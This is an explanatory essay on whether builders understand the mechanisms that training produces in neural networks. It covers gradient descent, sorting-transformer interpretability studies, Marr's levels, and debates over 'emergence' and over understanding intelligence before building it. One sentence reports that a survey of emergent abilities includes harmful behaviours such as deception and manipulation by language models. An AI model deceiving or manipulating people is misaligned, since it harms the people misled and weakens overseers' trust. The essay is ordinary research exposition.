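# Emergent and Designed Mechanisms in AI: Can Builders Understand How Their Systems Think?

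## What separates a designed mechanism from one found by search?

A system's mechanism is its parts and how they interact to produce a behaviour. A clockmaker can describe a clock's mechanism before building it. The builders of today's most capable AI systems (frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) cannot do this. They specify a task, a general form and a supply of data, and an automated search determines the rest. Nobody writes down how such a system adds two numbers or recalls a capital city. Some researchers hold that builders should specify the causal structure of advanced AI, so that they could state in advance which internal parts affect which others and what would change if one part were different. Others try to explain the structures that search produces after the fact. Both groups rely on a distinction between design and search that is real but easy to overstate.

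### What builders set and what training sets

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made of small units. Each unit multiplies each of its several input numbers by a number called a weight, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The output feeds further units. The weights determine what the network computes, so the same arrangement of units may tell dogs from cats with one set of weights and produce nonsense with another.

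Training sets a network's weights, usually by gradient descent, which can be illustrated with a single weight. Suppose the output is *w* × *x* and the builder wants the network to double numbers. The weight starts at 1. For the input 3, the network gives 3 when it should give 6, so the squared error, or loss, is 9. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is 2 × (3 − 6) × 3 = −18. Because the slope is negative, a slightly larger weight would reduce the loss. The update rule is new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope). With a learning rate of 0.01, the weight moves to 1.18, the output to 3.54 and the loss to about 6.05. After a few dozen such steps, the weight settles at 2, a value the builder never entered. In a large language model, the same kind of rule adjusts billions of weights at once, and the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next word, or piece of a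 word, in a text.

The builders choose the architecture (how many units there are and how they connect), the objective (what counts as error) and the data. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) counts the architecture among the hyperparameters, the settings other than the weights that define a network and its training, along with the learning rate and the method of picking the random starting weights. The builders do not choose the algorithm that the finished network runs. The philosophers Kästner and Crook similarly write in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that programmers specify an architecture before training, and that a learned structure they did not specify then arises. Researchers often call this structure emergent, though the meaning of "emergent" is disputed.

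In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei quotes Chris Olah, his fellow co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but the plant's exact shape is still hard to predict or explain. Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, thinks the metaphor quickly conveys that people can create a thing without fully understanding it, but leaves out what they don't understand. When a company publishes its model's weights, anyone can read every number and follow every multiplication, but people lack an account of how those numbers produce the model's behaviour.

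### Construction and factorisation

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *Search versus design* gives the fullest statement of the contrast. It describes design as a loop with two alternating phases. In construction, an engineer puts available materials together until something works. In factorisation, the engineer rearranges the result into parts, each with a description short enough to keep in mind and accurate enough to rely on. For example, a programmer might wrap a long, fiddly piece of code in a function that takes a curve and a starting point and returns the curve's lowest point. The programmer can then use the function by remembering that description, without keeping the details of the code in mind.

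Flint calls such a description a helpful story, and an artefact together with its helpful story an abstraction layer. The story must be simple and accurate. By "simple" he means convenient for a human mind, not necessarily short, since people easily follow tangled social situations but struggle with compact ideas in abstract algebra. By "accurate" he means that someone can treat the part as if it really were that simple without being harmed or surprised. A comprehensible artefact is an abstraction layer built from comprehensible parts, with only a limited amount of construction joining them. A car is comprehensible in this sense because its engine has its own helpful story, as do the engine's parts, while a tree is still not comprehensible after centuries of botany.

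A network that sorts photographs of dogs from photographs of cats is a good abstraction layer, because the description "image in, label out" is simple and roughly accurate. But it isn't a comprehensible artefact, because nobody can break it down further. Most users of AI products already have this kind of simple description of what the product does, and the disagreement is about its internal workings.

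On this account, search constructs a mechanism without factorising it. Gradient descent computes the error and its slope, moves the weights a little, and repeats. Nothing in this loop rewards a part for having a short description. Flint adds that the great majority of possible Python programs that run are tangled, and only a tiny subset are readable. The same presumably holds for networks, so a process that doesn't aim for readability will almost surely produce an unreadable one.

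The counting argument seems right about chance, but it is weaker on whether training itself favours order, and there is a little evidence that training does. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained a very small transformer to sort lists of ten numbers. (The transformer is the architecture behind current language models; its components called attention heads let each position in a sequence draw information from other positions.) Early in training, the model's two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they split the range between them, and an estimate of the model's complexity, based on how far the weights can drift before the error rises, went down. This happened even without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that many researchers credit with producing simpler solutions. So gradient descent found a division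 of labour that nobody had specified. But mathematical simplicity is not the same as readability, as Flint insists, and Urdshals and Urdshals already knew what sorting is and had a model small enough to inspect whole.

### Two ways to get a sorting program

In Flint's example, a person who has never heard of the textbook sorting methods needs to sort lists of integers from smallest to largest, and one wrong answer would be fatal. The person can write a program or train a neural network.

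A handwritten program for sorting a list of numbers can be very short. It finds the smallest number, moves it to the end of a second list, and repeats until the first list is empty. Every number moved is at least as large as those moved before it, so the second list is always in order. Each step shortens the first list, so the program must stop. This argument doesn't depend on the length of the list or the size of the numbers, so it covers lists that nobody has tried. A reader can also check separately that the first step finds the smallest number and that the second moves it without losing it.

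Flint grants the network's builder every advantage. The builder knows exactly what "sorted" means, can generate unlimited training examples and understands the whole range of possible inputs. Even if the trained network passed every test, Flint would refuse to deploy it, because any set of tests contains a longest list and a largest integer, and nothing guarantees the network's behaviour beyond them. Instead, he would factorise the network after the fact, as someone who had no say in its construction. He would go through the layers, watch numbers pass through, write pseudocode for larger and larger pieces, and finally check whether the pseudocode amounts to a correct method.

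*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, October 2026) comes close to testing this. The researchers trained many two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different integers, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They then removed the second attention layer from trained models that all sorted lists of that length perfectly. Some models went on sorting as before, while the accuracy of the others dropped to about zero, which showed that two different mechanisms had produced the same behaviour.

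In the "single-stage" models, one attention layer picks out a few numbers slightly larger than the current one, and later computation appears to select among them. In the "two-stage" models, the first attention layer deals mainly with close neighbours and the second with larger jumps. Gatmiry and colleagues hypothesize that the first layer may also give the second an upper limit on where the next number can lie. In experiments that support this, they forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, and the second layer's focus followed.

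On longer lists the two-stage models kept sorting almost perfectly, but the single-stage models failed because they are unreliable when numbers are close together. For *K* different integers drawn from 1 to *N*, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1). With a range of 256, the average gap is about 15 for 16 numbers, about 2 for 128 numbers, and exactly 1 for all 256. Because 16 random numbers rarely crowd together, both kinds of model would have passed any amount of ordinary testing at the training length. Someone who knew the mechanism would have known to try a run of consecutive integers. Among models trained on lists of 32, the single-stage ones got 89 per cent of positions right on a fully consecutive list, and the two-stage ones got all of them right. The expected frequency of such a list in the training data was about 10⁻³⁹.

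The experiment also shows that a builder's settings can determine which mechanism a model learns, even though no builder could have predicted the mechanism from the settings beforehand. When the starting weights in both layers had a typical size of 0.010, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. When the second layer's weights started at 0.013 instead, all of them did, and when only the first layer's were raised, to 0.012, none did.

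I would not lean on this as a general vindication of the essay, though.

The failure on longer lists occurs only in models with one attention head per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, every model handled longer lists, whichever mechanism it used. On the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, the single-stage models handled longer lists better.

### Three things to understand, and Marr's levels

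A builder can understand a system's training procedure, learned algorithm or behaviour without understanding the other two. In the sorting experiment, the researchers had written the training procedure and could measure the behaviour, but they had to remove layers, map where the attention went and force it onto chosen numbers to uncover the learned algorithm. It was that algorithm that explained which lists the model would sort incorrectly.

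Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe the gap as one of length. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. The trained network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can tell from inspecting them how it distinguishes a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording think understanding requires a compact description. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without ever losing, but nobody has found a comparable set for Go. They suspect that tasks which draw on a complicated world may have no compact description, though they don't rule one out.

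Knowing how a model was trained helps predict some of its behaviour. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a prediction that McCoy and colleagues derived from the training objective alone: a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency should not matter. GPT-4 (2023) counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent of the time when it was 29. The objective explains why accuracy was higher for 30, the more common number, but not what steps the model goes through when it counts.

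The usual vocabulary for these distinctions comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. His 1982 book describes three levels for analysing a system that processes information. The computational level covers the problem and its ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that reach or approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers how those steps are physically carried out. Marr used a cash register as an example. At the computational level it does addition, so the order of the items doesn't affect the total. At the algorithmic level it might add column by column and carry. At the implementation level it might use cogs or chips. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives a matching example for a language model. At the computational level, the model completes sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic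 level, it first finds the subject, then determines whether the subject is singular or plural, then determines the verb form. At the implementation level, particular neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural.

The programmer of the handwritten sorter can describe it at the computational and algorithmic levels before running it, and a compiler takes care of the implementation. The builders of a trained network know its objective, which belongs to the computational level, and every weight, which belongs to the implementation level, but they don't know the algorithm it uses. Trott similarly describes the problem as a gap between levels of analysis.

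Marr's levels fit the three kinds of understanding imperfectly. The computational level concerns what a system should compute, and actual behaviour can fall short of that, as the counting errors show. The training procedure has no level, and Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, proposed adding learning as a further level above the computational one. The word "algorithm" is also ambiguous. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that some earlier authors applied Marr's levels to the learning process, so that the algorithmic level meant the training method, whereas newer work applies them to the trained model. Two people can therefore disagree about whether anyone "knows the algorithm" of a language model and both be correct. The framework itself has changed and is disputed. An early version by Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to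 Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four levels, and the neuroscientist Pillow (2024) argues against the framework, partly because of the rise of deep learning.

### The vocabulary of the missing middle

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to describe a network at the algorithmic level, using its weights and internal activity to work out what methods it has learned.

A basic cognitive operation is a simple step of thought, such as adding the prices of two coffees. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for something, such as one that appears whenever a text concerns Texas. Features seldom correspond to single neurons. Amodei reports that most individual neurons in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts, and that researchers had to look for combinations of neurons instead.

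A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one operation. When one of Anthropic's models is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". In the small sorting model that Urdshals and Urdshals studied, one circuit directs attention to the next larger number and another copies that number to the output.

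An intervention is a change to an internal part of a running network, made to see its effect. Removing the second attention layer from a sorting model was one example. In another, Anthropic artificially strengthened a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Watching a network can show which activity accompanies a behaviour, while interventions give evidence about which activity causes it. How much evidence a given explanation needs is a hard question.

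### A difference of degree

Every trained system contains designed parts, such as the attention head, which people invented and whose arithmetic they can state. For the sorting experiment, Gatmiry and colleagues deliberately left out positional encodings, the signals that tell a transformer where each item stands in the sequence, because a network that encodes absolute positions cannot extend to lists longer than those it trained on. This human decision made success on longer lists possible, and training determined which models achieved it. Designers can also influence the mechanism through the training data. Urdshals and Urdshals found that the typical gaps between numbers in the training lists influence whether the two heads split the number range or one suppresses the other's copying.

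Search can also contribute to software that people otherwise maintain by hand. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting Task* (2025) notes that deep learning has led to improvements that are now part of the standard C++ sorting routine in LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools.

Design often falls short of its ideal too. Programmers who construct too much and factorise too little end up with code that nobody can follow, and Flint remarks that they then proceed by trial and error, much as search does. A helpful story about how a mechanism works can also be wrong. While writing a small script to set up cloud-computing projects, Flint received an error code that by convention means "access forbidden", and he spent some time trying to fix his login, which was working. He tried the names of existing and nonexistent projects, compared the replies, and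 found that the service also returned this code for projects that did not exist yet.

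## Does calling intelligence "emergent" explain it?

People often describe intelligence as emergent, in both brains and language models. Writers on AI use the word in at least three senses, and a claim can be true in one sense and false in another.

Some people use "emergent" to mean structure that nobody specified, such as the division of labour that training produced between the two heads of the small sorting network. Others mean a property that a whole system has but none of its parts has, such as a network's ability to add two numbers. Still others mean an ability that appears suddenly, absent in small models but present in larger ones. Something can be emergent in one of these senses but not another. A clock tells the time although no single cog does, but the clockmaker specified every cog. A program that does nothing until its author writes the last line gains its ability suddenly,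 but that ability is entirely designed.

Research on language models mostly uses "emergent" in the sudden sense. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that most of the roughly 100 papers covered by a recent survey use the word this way. The survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also applies it to harmful behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

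### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, attacks the use of "emergence" as an explanation in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released, and to the "life force" that biologists once credited with animating living matter.

Yudkowsky starts from the usual definition of emergent phenomena as high-level behaviours that arise from many interacting low-level elements. Everything larger than a quark fits this definition, so calling a market crash emergent doesn't explain why it happened. Similarly, coming to believe that intelligence is emergent gives a person no reason to change their predictions about any actual mind. The hypothesis also describes no internal mechanism that someone could imagine changing to work out what would follow. Finally, Yudkowsky argues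 that because the answer feels like knowledge, people stop asking the question even though it remains unanswered.

He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magic", and checking whether the sentence still fits the same observations. If the word is deleted from "arithmetic is an emergent ability of language models", a reader no longer learns that nobody programmed the arithmetic. But the reader loses no information about how a model adds, because the original sentence didn't contain any.

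Yudkowsky doesn't object to the verb "emerges" in a statement such as "chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics," which refers to a specific, testable theory. The essay is part of his wider case for understanding intelligence before building it, but his argument about the word doesn't depend on that case.

The essay names nobody who makes the error, and several readers objected that they had only used "emergent" as a description. But something close to the error does occur in writing on AI. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, considers a network that suddenly becomes able to solve some type of mathematical problem for reasons nobody understands. He suggests that, by analogy with other sciences, we can guess that the contributions of individual neurons have become established in the behaviour of the whole, but that guess would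 fit any ability of any network.

The same paper also gives a real explanation of why extra layers let a network compute things that a single layer can't. Havlík points out that if every layer were linear, the whole stack would be equivalent to one layer, just as multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6. The simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its sum prevents this. Anyone can test this explanation, which doesn't depend on the word "emergence", by removing the nonlinear functions.

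### What the word rules out

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence* argues that "emergent" does not apply to everything, because "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" conveys something that "consciousness is a phenomenon" does not. If the word did apply to everything, using it would not rule anything out.

Calling intelligence "emergent" may add the claim that no single part produces it. A traffic jam, for example, might be caused by a crash that closes five of six lanes, or by many drivers who each brake a little harder than the car in front. Calling the jam emergent rules out the crash. Similarly, people once thought that the queen directed a bee colony, then discovered that the colony's activity comes from many bees acting on their own. For a neural network, the claim can be tested, and it can be false. Some of the sorting networks, for instance, needed only one of their two attention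 layers.

I think this reply shows that the word "emergent" isn't empty, but it does much less to show that the word explains anything. Someone who knows that no single unit does addition can rule out finding it in one unit, but still has to find out how the units do it together.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay used superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some materials at low temperatures, as a test case. One reader called it and ferromagnetism perfect examples of emergent phenomena. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the problem was that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too. Another reader disagreed with him, because a lump of material that doesn't superconduct consists of smaller pieces that don't superconduct either, so nothing new has appeared in the whole. A third pointed out that "non-superconductivity" could mean ordinary conduction, a behaviour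 that also arises from many particles together, or merely the absence of superconductivity, which isn't a behaviour in its own right.

On the whole-system reading, the second reader is right, and the word "emergent" does rule something out. But the physics that explains superconductivity describes how electrons pair up and why heat breaks the pairs apart. Someone who knew only that superconductivity was emergent could not have said whether cooling a metal would help produce it.

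Another defence of the word "emergent" is that it marks a level at which simpler laws apply. For example, an engineer can calculate how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density, without tracking individual molecules. A later reply to Yudkowsky builds on this idea with a narrower definition, meant to stop the word from fitting everything. Under this definition, heat and noise from traffic aren't emergent, because they only add disorder, but the eye is. Eyes evolved independently more than 20 times, from different cells, and biologists recognise them all as eyes by what they do. Readers objected that the new definition still relied on vague terms such as "complex", and one said that giving a better concept an old name doesn't answer the criticism of the old concept.

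That objection seems fair to me, but the example of the eyes still illustrates a good point. A description of what a thing does can be true and useful across very different mechanisms. It can also hide a difference that matters. For example, "it sorts" was true of both kinds of sorting network at the training length, but it didn't show which would fail on longer lists.

### Derivable only by simulation

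The philosopher Mark Bedau tries to give the whole-system sense a definite meaning in *Weak Emergence* (1997). He starts from the tension that emergent phenomena are supposed to consist of underlying processes and also be somehow independent of them. He rejects "strong" emergence, in which the whole has causal powers that don't come from its parts, because it is uncomfortably like magic and has no evident use in science. He instead calls a large-scale state of a system "weakly" emergent if it follows from the rules governing the parts, the starting state and any outside influences, but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step.

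His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Anyone who has worked through those four steps can tell, without simulating the rest, that on an otherwise empty grid the glider will be 1,000 cells away after 4,000 steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, churns and throws off debris, and the only known way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

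So weak emergence does exclude something, since the glider's long journey doesn't qualify and the R pentomino's fate apparently does. ("Apparently", because Bedau knows of no proof that a short cut is impossible in this case and relies on the evidence that nobody has found one. For the game in general there is a proof that no procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever stabilise.)

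Bedau also concedes a good deal that Yudkowsky would want. He calls weak emergence the rule rather than the exception, and allows that even a knife's ability to slice bread might qualify. One of his examples is the property of producing a glider within the first 100 steps. Having this property is weakly emergent for most starting patterns that have it, and lacking it is weakly emergent for most that don't. Yudkowsky's retort about non-superconductivity therefore succeeds against this definition, even though it fails against the looser whole-system one. Someone who learns that the outcome is weakly emergent knows that they will have to run the game, but still doesn't know what will happen.

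Running a system many times can still reveal laws. Bedau notes that a person can try random starting patterns, measure how often gliders appear, and state a small probabilistic law. Counts of how many sorting networks learned each method support laws of the same kind. These laws are useful to a builder, but they don't explain why any particular network learned the method it did.

Calling a neural network's behavior emergent in Bedau's sense is a stronger claim than people usually intend. It means, for a model's arithmetic, that there is no shorter way to get from the weights to the answers than running the model. The claim that nobody has found a shorter way is weaker, and research can overturn it. For example, knowing how the single-stage sorting networks worked was enough to predict one kind of error. Bedau insists that his definition concerns which derivations exist, not which ones people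 know, so even a being with unlimited computing speed would have to simulate the system. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that critics such as Wilson (2013) doubt this and think the definition can only describe the limits of our knowledge. Interpretability research keeps moving those limits, so it is risky to treat what we don't know today as a property of the network.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

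In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues gave "emergent" its now usual meaning in AI. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. One example was three-digit addition. In the figures that Krakauer and colleagues repeat, a model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

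Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from how answers are scored. The usual test gives no credit for an answer with even one wrong digit. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵.

| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right |
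|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 59% |

Skill on single digits increases by 0.1 with each row. The first increase adds about 5 percentage points to the score and the last adds about 26, so steady improvement looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sharp rise.

The same arithmetic, applied roughly to the three-digit sums, removes the leap. If each answer had three independent digits, scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. For each doubling of model size, the whole-answer score rises by about 6 percentage points between the first two models and about 19 between the last two. The rise in per-digit accuracy slows from about 19 points to about 13. This is only an estimate, because some answers have four digits and carrying makes one digit depend on another. The largest model was also more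 than 13 times the size of the next, so these three figures couldn't have shown how abrupt the change was.

Smoother scoring didn't settle the matter. Schaeffer and colleagues showed the effect for some of the abilities on the original list, and others have questioned how far it generalises. Someone adding up a bill may care only whether the total is right, so a model can suddenly become useful to them even if its underlying skill grew steadily. Lu and colleagues (2024) separately propose that many of the apparently new abilities arise because larger models are better at using examples in a prompt and following instructions.

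Neither side of the dispute explained how a model adds. By Wei and colleagues' definition, calling an ability emergent means that one way of predicting it from smaller models failed. If someone then finds a smoother measure that does extrapolate, the ability is no longer emergent, even though the networks haven't changed.

### What an explanation would have to add

Krakauer and colleagues would still call an ability of a language model emergent, even if it didn't appear abruptly, but they think anyone who uses the word should be able to identify a small number of higher-level variables inside the network that are enough to predict what it does. Pressure and density are such variables for water, since a person who knows them gains very little by also knowing where each molecule is.

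The condition is about what happens inside the network, because performance alone can't show where an ability came from. In physics, emergent behaviour is complicated behaviour that results from interactions among many simple, nearly identical parts. Training, by contrast, adjusts each weight individually to fit a large body of human writing, so a complicated ability may have come from the text. If training has in effect programmed the behaviour, Krakauer and colleagues would hardly call it emergent, even if nobody specified the structure that produces it.

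Their nearest candidate is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had given it. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious, because they see only weak evidence that the network uses this representation to choose legal moves. They also cite another group that described it as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, which would make it less compact than it first seemed.

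Krakauer and colleagues are stricter still about emergent intelligence, which they define as using compact concepts to solve a wide range of problems with little modification. Physicists did this, for example, when they extended the inverse-square law from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. A calculator doesn't meet the definition because it can't adapt any of its many efficient methods to a new purpose. In September 2025, the researchers considered such intelligence unproven in language models. Higher scores since then wouldn't by themselves change that judgment, which depends on how a system solves problems. Readers who judge intelligence by which problems a system solves won't accept this definition.

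Under this stricter use, nobody can properly call an ability emergent until someone has found the internal variables, and by then those variables explain it. Yudkowsky accepts the phrase "emerges from" under much the same conditions. The two positions differ more over vocabulary than over what an explanation needs: parts, an account of how they interact, and some result that would prove the account wrong. Whether every ability has a compact account of this kind is a separate question. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers as finding that only an overwhelmingly large causal graph could faithfully describe their model's mechanisms.

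Suppose a researcher claims that a small network adds two-digit numbers by the school method, with one component detecting whether the units digits add up to ten or more and another then adding one to the tens. If so, switching off the first component should change the network's answer to 47 + 38 from 85 to 75, but leave its answer to 41 + 32 at 73. If the network still answers 85, the researcher is wrong, at least about that component. The claim that addition emerges from the network's weights is consistent with either result.

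## Must intelligence be understood before it can be built?

Yudkowsky's complaint about the word "emergent" is part of a longer argument that people should find out what intelligence is before they try to build it. The argument contains two claims. The first is that builders who don't understand intelligence will fail to produce it. The second is that they may well succeed but shouldn't try, because they couldn't predict or control the result. An alchemist, for example, could cause an explosion without knowing why his powder burned. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. The history of AI so far bears mainly on the first.

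### The case for understanding first

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes the mind as a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another. It compares such a part to the heart, which has no special role in chasing prey but supplies oxygen to the whole body, so a person without one would die rather than just hunt more slowly. If minds are like this, building one part of a mind, however well, doesn't produce even a small amount of intelligence.

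Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's earlier failure on "physics envy", the hope that a single principle such as logic or parallel processing would produce everything a mind does. He expected the true account to be long, and he divided his own into five levels: code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He also thought human designers had an advantage over evolution. If the genes for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each occurred independently in a fifth of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Each part therefore has to be useful immediately and become common before evolution can build on it. A designer can plan several parts that do nothing until all are in place.

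The same paper calls neural networks "generically" intelligent but not generally intelligent. Yudkowsky granted that people could train them on any problem where small changes bring small improvements, provided the slope of improvement is gentle enough for the available computing power. That condition turned out to matter a great deal, because the range of such problems grows as computers get faster, and the condition sets no limit on that growth.

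His thought experiment *Artificial Addition* (2007) concerns people who add as effortlessly as they see, with just as little idea how they do it. Their calculators look up sums that experts have typed in for numbers up to a hundred, so entering 200 plus 200 gives an error message. A table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 100 has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries, and one for numbers up to 9,999 would have 100 million. The school method needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying, and it works for numbers of any length. Someone who knows this method can see that typing in more sums could never replace it.

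The experts in the story don't know the method, so they propose ways around it: more stored sums, a computer as powerful as a brain, artificial evolution, or a machine that reads ordinary language and learns arithmetic from the Web. One suggests training a neural network to add, without its makers learning how it does so. Yudkowsky objects to all of these proposals because nobody is looking for the missing insight. He states his conclusion very strongly: "Until you know your idea will work, it won't."

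Taken literally, that claim was wrong about addition, its own example. Language models learned to add from text, much of it from the Web, and researchers have trained small networks to add from examples alone. Nobody gave these networks a method. The researchers knew how to add, but they needed that knowledge only to supply examples and check answers, which the people in the story could have done in their heads. Yudkowsky's point about lookup tables still holds, because a network that had only stored sums would fail on new ones.

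He was more careful a year later in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008). There he lists five ways in which people hoped to build AI without understanding it:

- run the best available neural networks on a supercomputer as powerful as the brain
- wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet
- enter a huge number of common-sense facts
- copy a human brain part by part
- evolve an intelligence by brute force

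He granted that copying a brain or rerunning evolution would eventually work, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. But he held that building intelligence without understanding it was difficult, and that people who skipped the understanding had no good grounds for their hopes. Alchemists memorised what acids do to things, and chemistry became much easier once people knew about atoms and molecules.

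Yudkowsky didn't extend the concession to the supercomputer running neural networks. Of the five, this is the closest to what AI companies later did, though they also used algorithms developed after 2008, such as the transformer, which dates from 2017. But its inventors weren't working from a theory of intelligence either.

The essay opens with a man who admires neural networks because they solve problems in ways nobody understands. Yudkowsky answers that ignorance is a fact about the person, so it can't be what makes the network work. He is right, but a better argument for the man's view is that a search can try networks no person would have thought of, so the builders' understanding doesn't limit what it finds. When the man then proposes to build AI without understanding it, Yudkowsky replies that even if he could, he couldn't predict a good outcome. This is a reason not to build such a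 system, but it gives no reason to expect the attempt to fail.

### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, who was debating the future of AI with Yudkowsky at the time, doubted that insight would contribute so much. He argued that "some systems can just be a mass of details", which people master by learning those details. He also found the record of great insights in AI discouraging. Yudkowsky answered, correctly, that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time are separate questions. The difference still matters because people could build intelligent machines long before they discover a compact theory of intelligence.

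Hanson tried to quantify the insights that Yudkowsky's argument required. Twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply its power by 2²⁰, or about a million. He thought even that would be far too little for one project to outgrow the rest of the world, which was the larger question they were debating. He had also seen AI researchers reuse a handful of architectures, and he believed their systems had far too little content, meaning both facts and whatever helps a system attend to the right things.

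Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how much training would achieve. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He viewed Cyc, a long-running project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, more favorably, although he wasn't sure it would lead anywhere. But he also told Yudkowsky that AI builders would have to find a way to inherit large chunks of what humanity already knows. Training a network on a large share of the world's writing does roughly that, without anyone having to enter the facts. Hanson seems to have been right that much of the ability would come from existing human knowledge, but wrong about how AI systems would acquire it.

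### Teaching a machine without knowing what it learns

The idea of building a mind by search is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how anyone could program a computer to pass for a person in conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working at that rate might do it in fifty years if they made no mistakes. That would be roughly a billion digits, and he wanted a faster method.

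Turing suggested writing a program for a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. The teacher, he noted, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict some of what the pupil did. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

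Turing thought the experimenter would still need some understanding. Someone who traced the cause of a weakness could choose a likely remedy, and so would progress faster than natural selection. He also thought the teacher would need some form of language, because the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information they can give the pupil. He had taught one such machine a few things, but considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He didn't call any of this proof. He considered starting with chess or with sense organs and English, and recommended trying both.

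Almost seventy years later, Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training by reward), claimed that experience had decided the matter. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that general methods that use computation eventually work best, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. A researcher with a fixed amount of computing power can improve a program mainly by adding human knowledge. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available.

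Suppose that hand-written knowledge improves a program as much as eight times the computing power would. If the price of computation halves every two years, then after six years the same money buys eight times as much, and a rival without that knowledge can catch up. But the makers of the hand-written program can buy cheaper computation too, so Sutton's argument also needs the premise that built-in knowledge tends to stop a system from making full use of extra computation. He supports this premise with cases, including chess, Go and computer vision, rather than a proof.

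Sutton also gives a reason to expect the pattern. He writes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so people should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity. Yudkowsky in 2002, Hanson in 2008 and Sutton in 2019 all thought that a mind contains an enormous amount of detail. Yudkowsky expected designers to plan how this detail would be organised, Hanson expected many developers to accumulate and share it, and Sutton wanted to find it by search.

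Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had put a great deal of ingenuity into the systems that Sutton credited to computation. One of his examples is the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images, which applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. Engineers chose this arrangement because they knew that an object's position in a picture does not change what it is. For each colour channel, a three-by-three-pixel filter has nine weights, which the network reuses at every position, whereas a unit connected to every pixel of a 100-by-100 image would need 10,000. Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, summarises Brooks as denying that anyone was ever looking at pure search and learning.

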